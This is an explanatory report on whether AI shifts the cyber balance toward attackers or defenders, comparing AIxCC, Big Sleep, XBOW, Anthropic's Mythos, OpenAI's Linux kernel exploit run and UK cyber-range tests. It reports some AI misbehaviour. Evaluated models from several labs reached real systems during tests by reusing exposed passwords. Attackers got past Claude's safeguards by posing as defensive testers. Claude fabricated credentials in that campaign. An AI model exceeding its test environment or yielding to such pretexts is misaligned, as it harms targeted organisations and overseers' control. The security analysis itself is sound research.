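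Suppose an attacker must get past k defenses on each attempt and has probability q of passing each one. If the attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q^k)^n. With five defenses and a 50% chance of passing each, a single attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, but 100 attempts give the attacker a 96% chance of getting in. Adding five more defenses of the same quality would cut that to about 9%. Whether AI favors attackers or defenders therefore depends on whether it increases the number of attempts more than the number of defenses.

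Real attempts aren't independent. Lohn points out that a failed one can reveal the attacker's methods and help defenders stop the next. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Lohn seems to have become more pessimistic about layered defenses. In May, his *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) called them promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was warning that such attackers could defeat them, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

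Lohn also imagines a weak attacking system that finds a thousand flaws and a strong defending system that finds and fixes a million. If both find flaws at random, the attacker may well have found one that the defender missed, but if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has no unfixed flaw to exploit.

AIxCC offers a rough test of how much the searches overlap. The seven teams' systems made 203 finds of 54 planted flaws, so an average of nearly four systems found each one. Yet Team Atlanta's system, which found the most, missed 11 flaws that at least one rival found. Up to seven of those were in the Java project on which it failed completely. A defender with the best system should therefore expect to miss some flaws that a worse system would catch, sometimes because of a simple fault such as a broken installation.

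Defenders have advantages once an attacker is inside their network. They can run large models on powerful machines, while the attacker has to use a small model or send data out and risk detection. They can also slow down suspicious activity or require a person to approve it. But Lohn notes that anyone can search open-source code for flaws without touching a victim's machines. These advantages therefore don't apply to the work AIxCC automated.

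He concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense. He thinks AI will probably make systems more secure if defenders can keep up with newly discovered flaws. The backlog of unfixed reports makes that doubtful for open-source projects. He also thinks defenders could gain more than attackers from working faster, because attackers are already fast and patching is often much slower than it has to be.

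CNAS agrees that AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but gives three reasons why that might change, one of which is cost. If the best results require a lot of computing, defenders may not be able to afford them for all their software, while an attacker can pick one part to search. Team Atlanta spent about $2,150 per scored challenge, so a company with a thousand separate components would pay over $2 million at that rate. The problem is smaller for open-source code than for software a company has written for itself, because one open-source fix can protect every user and many organizations can share the bill.

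Withers's other reasons are full automation and reliability. Sophisticated cyberattacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which he thinks helps explain their modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI that could carry out an entire attack would remove that limit. Unreliable AI hurts defenders more than attackers. A patch that breaks a hospital's software is a disaster for the hospital, while an attacker who doesn't care about collateral damage can try again if an attack fails.

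The effect may depend on the size of the target. A Lawfare essay argues that automation changes least when states attack large, well-funded organizations, and may even calm conflict between states, though attackers who find their work getting harder might gamble on a single dramatic strike. The essay's argument is compatible with the concern in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* about organizations that lag behind, since a small clinic that patches late could be in more danger even if a large bank is not.

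### Whether defenders should build attackers

Zhuo and colleagues conclude from the misuse argument that defenders should build AI agents that attack. They expect the typical attacker to be a criminal who wants to make money from many victims and can tolerate failing with most of them. Such a person could profitably attack small or obscure systems that were never worth an expert's time. To anticipate such criminals, the researchers want tests that cover every stage of an attack, and agents that learn from practice instead of following a fixed procedure.

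One proposal would confine these agents to isolated, closely monitored replicas of real systems. What the agents learned would then go into separate models that can only detect and repair flaws, which defenders could safely release.

The proposal would help with a problem that AIxCC left open. Maintainers need to know which reported flaws an attacker could exploit, and they often can't tell from a crash alone. But a working exploit is much more dangerous to leak than a crash report. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such agents in responsible hands may be even harder than building them. Their case is strongest for organizations that can already protect their most sensitive systems, and it is a weak argument for publishing the agents.

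### What attackers have done so far

Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may not want tools that are unreliable and easy to detect. They reply that phishing kits and ready-made exploit tools were also unreliable at first, and criminals used them anyway. Events since mid-2025 support their reply.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest case. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers got around the model's safeguards partly by pretending to do defensive security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also invented some login credentials and presented public information as secret, so the attackers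 had to check its results.

Adkins and colleagues describe earlier cases, including Russian malware that used a language model to generate commands and an extortionist who used Claude to choose which data to steal and how much to demand. These cases show that attackers have gained from AI, but mainly in tasks that AIxCC did not test. The espionage group relied mostly on existing open-source tools. None of this is evidence that attackers are using systems like the finalists' to find new flaws, though a careful attacker who did so would have good reason to hide it.

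Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That implies about 1,400 exploited flaws by mid-November, roughly double the figure for all of 2025, which was under 700.

This doesn't show that AI did the exploiting. Attackers may have had more published flaws to choose from, and a count of flaws doesn't measure how many victims each one had. So far, attackers are known to have exploited two of the public flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. The usual rate would predict six. These numbers are small, and attackers may still exploit the others.

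On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which runs an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports.

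By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then. Attackers had a working exploit within five days of the fixes, far less than the old average of three weeks. The comparison is loose, because they could study the published fixes, and attackers had exploited famous flaws within days even before AI could help them. AI had given defenders the chance to fix PHP first, but each website was still exposed until somebody installed the update.

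## How Big Sleep, XBOW and the frontier laboratories' results compare

AIxCC did not require contestants to turn a crash into an attack, which is the step the misuse argument depends on most. Other AI systems have taken that step. The startup XBOW attacks running websites with their owners' permission, and Anthropic and OpenAI test how well their own models can break into software. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. Google's Big Sleep is closer to AIxCC, since it searches source code for unknown flaws.

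People often quote these results together as if they measured the same thing.

| Evidence | Target | Access to source code | What counted as success | Human involvement | Exploit or patch | Cost | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC final, 2025 | 24 open-source projects, mostly with planted flaws | Yes | A crash through a supplied harness, or a patch that passed tests | None during the round | Patches only | $152 per "task success"; about $8,300 per planted flaw patched | DARPA, then organizers and contestants |
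| Big Sleep, since 2024 | Open-source software such as SQLite | Yes | A previously unknown flaw | An expert checks reports | Finds flaws; a separate agent writes patches | No public figure | Google |
| XBOW, 2025 | Companies' live websites and services | No | A company accepts the report | Staff helped select targets and reviewed every report | Demonstration exploits | No public figure | XBOW |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox test, 2026 | Known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | Yes | A working exploit | Researchers supplied the flaws | Exploits | No public figure | Anthropic |
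| OpenAI's Linux run, 2026 | The Linux kernel | Yes | Full control of a test machine, starting from a limited account | Researchers reviewed findings before reporting them | Both | $1,279 per exploited flaw | OpenAI |
| UK cyber range, 2026 | A simulated company network | Network test; internal access but no login | Completing the attack | None during the runs | Attack only | Median of $168 per success for the newer model | UK AI Security Institute |

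DARPA and the UK institute judged systems built by others. Companies judged XBOW's reports, but XBOW published the tally. For the other three rows, the evidence of success comes mainly from the developer.

### Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built Big Sleep, an agent that starts from a flaw developers have already fixed and looks for similar ones they missed. The team chose this approach because attackers kept exploiting such variants and fuzzing wasn't catching them, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero day vulnerability*. The known flaw helps the model decide where to look, much as the code changes did in AIxCC's delta scans.

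In November 2024, Google announced Big Sleep's first real find, an exploitable buffer overflow in the database engine SQLite. The team tried to rediscover the flaw by fuzzing and couldn't. But it called its results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer written for the particular target would be at least as effective, ITPro reports. One failed fuzzing attempt is much weaker evidence for AI than the AIxCC baseline, which covered 63 flaws.

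Google's *A summer of security* says that an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a second SQLite flaw in July 2025, which it describes as probably the first such case in the wild. Google said that only "threat actors" had known about the flaw and that it was at risk of exploitation, according to The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*.

If that is right, a defender found a flaw and got it fixed before attackers could use it, which is what DARPA hoped for. But SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* notes that Google would not explain how Big Sleep had foiled the attack, so outsiders can't tell how close the attackers were. Google's wording also implies that it already knew something about their plans. If so, that knowledge may have narrowed Big Sleep's search, and the people who gathered it deserve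 part of the credit.

In August 2025, the same week as the AIxCC results, Google announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found, mostly in open-source software such as the media tools FFmpeg and ImageMagick. Google said the agent had found and reproduced each one by itself, and that an expert had checked the reports before Google sent them. The number is close to the 18 zero-days DARPA announced, but Google had no 143-hour limit and did not say how many false leads its experts had discarded.

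By 2026 Google was using Big Sleep to find flaws and CodeMender, an agent based on its Gemini models, to fix them automatically. Together they cover the same two tasks as the AIxCC systems.

### XBOW

XBOW's program is an automated penetration tester, meaning it attacks a system, with permission, to find its weak points. It tests websites from outside, without their source code. This puts it closer to the position of an ordinary criminal than anything in AIxCC, and it can find faults that never crash a program, such as a page that exposes a password.

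The company tried the program on HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite outsiders to report flaws, sometimes for a reward. In XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company explains that it used language models and some manual work to read the programs' rules, then ranked the possible targets by how promising they looked. (One program still threw it out for using an automatic scanner.)

XBOW then tested each finding with separate checks it calls validators. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, a validator opened the page and checked whether the code ran. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, says he has good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Some validators still used a language model, and XBOW's staff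 reviewed every report before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it.

XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gives outcomes for 1,044 of them:

- Programs accepted 433. They had fixed 130 of these and acknowledged the other 303, mostly without going on to fix them.
- Another 208 were duplicates of earlier reports.
- Programs marked 209 as "informative", meaning that they required no action, and 36 as not applicable.
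- The remaining 158 were new or awaiting a decision.

Programs had accepted about 49% of the reports they had decided on. The share rises to 72% if duplicates are included, which are usually real flaws that somebody else reported first. Many of the "informative" reports also described real issues that a program's rules excluded, such as a flaw in another company's software. This record is respectable, but it contradicts the same post's statement that program owners had confirmed every submission as a real, actionable issue.

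XBOW lists 54 critical and 242 high-severity findings among 885 from the previous 90 days. But at least 270 or so of the 885 must have been duplicates or reports that programs rejected, because there were too few other findings to reach that total.

XBOW reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard in June 2025, and XBOW (2025) reports that it was first worldwide by August. The leaderboard counts the flaws each participant reports and weights them by importance, according to The Donut's *The top hacker in America is an AI bot* (2025). A program that can test thousands of sites at once could therefore rank far above a person who spends a month on one brilliant attack. XBOW's first place shows that AI could find common web flaws at scale in 2025, which is worrying for small websites, but not that XBOW was the most skilled hacker in America.

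### From competition puzzles to Mythos

Frontier laboratories test AI models' cyber ability with puzzles, known flaws, simulated networks and searches for flaws in real software. In a typical puzzle contest, called capture the flag, a competitor breaks into a small program or website to retrieve a hidden string of text.

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. It finished in the top 3% in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, and solved 19 of 20 challenges in a contest between AI and human teams. At an invitation-only event run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but then solved only two more in two days and dropped to 39th. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, though about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

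In two of the seven contests, teams defended a network against live attackers. Claude placed 10th of 28 in one and sixth of nine in the other, with some allowances that the human teams didn't get. It never logged in to one server that showed visitors an animated aquarium, because the text drawings of fish filled its working memory and it lost track of its task.

These contests give a fair picture of the models available around the time of the AIxCC final, which solved easy tasks quickly but failed at the hardest ones. In March 2026, Anthropic still described its Opus 4.6 model as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That gap would have helped defenders, but it lasted about a month.

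In April, Anthropic reported a test on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Mozilla had already patched the flaws, and the exploits worked against the engine running alone, so they weren't complete attacks on an up-to-date browser. The results still show that the shortage of exploit writers, which had kept many known flaws from being exploited, might not last.

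Because of this ability, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell freely also advertises it, so an outside assessment is useful. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

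Anthropic's best-known find illustrates the second point. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw lets an attacker take a machine offline. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on the thousand runs involved, which also produced several dozen other findings.

APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how the programmer who had committed the faulty code in 1998 later tried to replicate the discovery with Sonnet 4.6, a generally available model. The model formed hypotheses by reading the code and then checked them by running it. Because the programmer pointed the model at the code that contained the flaw, the attempt tested whether an ordinary model can recognize the mistake, which is much easier than finding the right file in a whole operating system.

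### OpenAI's Linux run

The closest later counterpart to AIxCC is OpenAI's October 2026 run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a pipeline that finds flaws, exploits them and drafts patches. "Root" is the account with full control of a Linux machine.

Scout agents first chose about 2.8 million lines of code, 7% of the total, as the most promising places to look, according to a Russian-language account, OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the later steps:

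1. The agents proposed 2,308 possible flaws.
2. They reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines.
3. They wrote 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. After OpenAI merged variants of the same flaw, 948 distinct ones remained.
4. They drafted a patch for each of the 948.

The test machines ran a standard version of Linux with its usual protections on. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI found at least ten techniques that the outside experts it consulted had never seen.

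All 948 exploits require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, so they would not let a stranger break into a server over the internet. They would be very useful to someone who had stolen an employee's password, or who rented space on a shared server and wanted to control the rest of it.

OpenNET also reports that only 21 of the root exploits worked in a tougher test, which used the locked-down setup from Google's kernelCTF contest. Contestants had demonstrated 26 in all of 2026, so a single automated run nearly matched a year of expert work. But 21 is only about 2% of 948. Administrators could block many such attacks without waiting for a patch by switching off parts of the kernel they don't need, a kind of defense that AIxCC did not measure.

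By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the flaws, prepared patches for 43 and begun public discussion of another 299. Developers working independently made some of these fixes. It is too early to judge the maintainers by the count of 61, since they could hardly have reviewed 948 patches in that time. The draft patches may also contain the kinds of error found in the AIxCC and 1Password studies.

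OpenAI's researchers review findings before reporting them, and the company sends some through *Patch the Planet* (2026), a program it runs with Trail of Bits, the AIxCC runner-up. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that Linux has also changed its procedure, so flaws found with AI now go through the public process with no period of secrecy. The reasoning is much like Anthropic's for shortening its disclosure deadlines, but the Linux rule also lets attackers read a report as soon as maintainers can.

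### Why $1,279 is not eight times $152

OpenAI's run cost $1.21 million in model fees, or $1,279 for each exploited flaw. That is about eight times DARPA's figure of $152, but the two are not directly comparable. DARPA divided by "task successes", which probably include many repeated crashes, while OpenAI divided by distinct flaws, each with a reproduction, a working exploit and a draft patch.

The AIxCC teams' cost of $8,300 per patched planted flaw is a better comparison, but still a poor one. It covers no exploits, and seven teams duplicated each other's work on software with few flaws to find, while OpenAI had one very large target. DARPA's costs include cloud computing, whereas OpenAI's are model fees at its own prices. Neither figure covers the salaries of the people who built the system or reviewed its output.

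OpenAI's July run is the best one for measuring a trend, since it had the same goal and much the same target. It used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by almost 60% over the next three months, even though developers were fixing the kernel during that time.

### Risk thresholds and the UK range

OpenAI uses tests like these to decide how tightly to control a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. GPT-5.6 Sol was one level lower, at "High". Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, according to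 OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*.

Outside testers partly disagree about how well Astra handles protected targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol.

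The UK's AI Security Institute reached a more alarming result on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a cyber range, the institute's term for a simulated network, representing a company that does sensitive research. Earlier ranges contained a weak route planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a median cost per success of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

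The test was easier than a real attack in a few ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding, which matters because Irregular saw almost no improvement in evasion. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login, so they effectively started as an attacker who had already got in. This may explain part of the disagreement with Irregular, since "hardened" can describe a network that is hard to break into or one that resists an intruder already inside.

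The institute had sensibly switched off internet access. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations, usually by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

OpenAI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the UK test, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. Thesis9 adds that OpenAI reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users.

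### Exploits, patches and who gets the tools

When OpenAI asked its agents for both exploits and patches, they produced both. Laboratory tests now directly support the premise that AI can develop a crash into an attack. These results rule out interpreting AIxCC as evidence that AI can repair flaws but not exploit them.

Working exploits also somewhat support the defenders' argument, because maintainers can use them to decide what to fix first, but maintainers still have to deploy correct fixes.

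DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems so that any maintainer could use them, while Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted their strongest cyber models to keep them from attackers. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because the published systems mostly rely on commercial models, whose developers still control access. A volunteer maintainer without approved access may therefore have to use a weaker model than a large company in Project Glasswing does.

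Restriction also does nothing to help defenders use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September 2026 that they can't yet do so, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Martin notes that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the preceding months, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.
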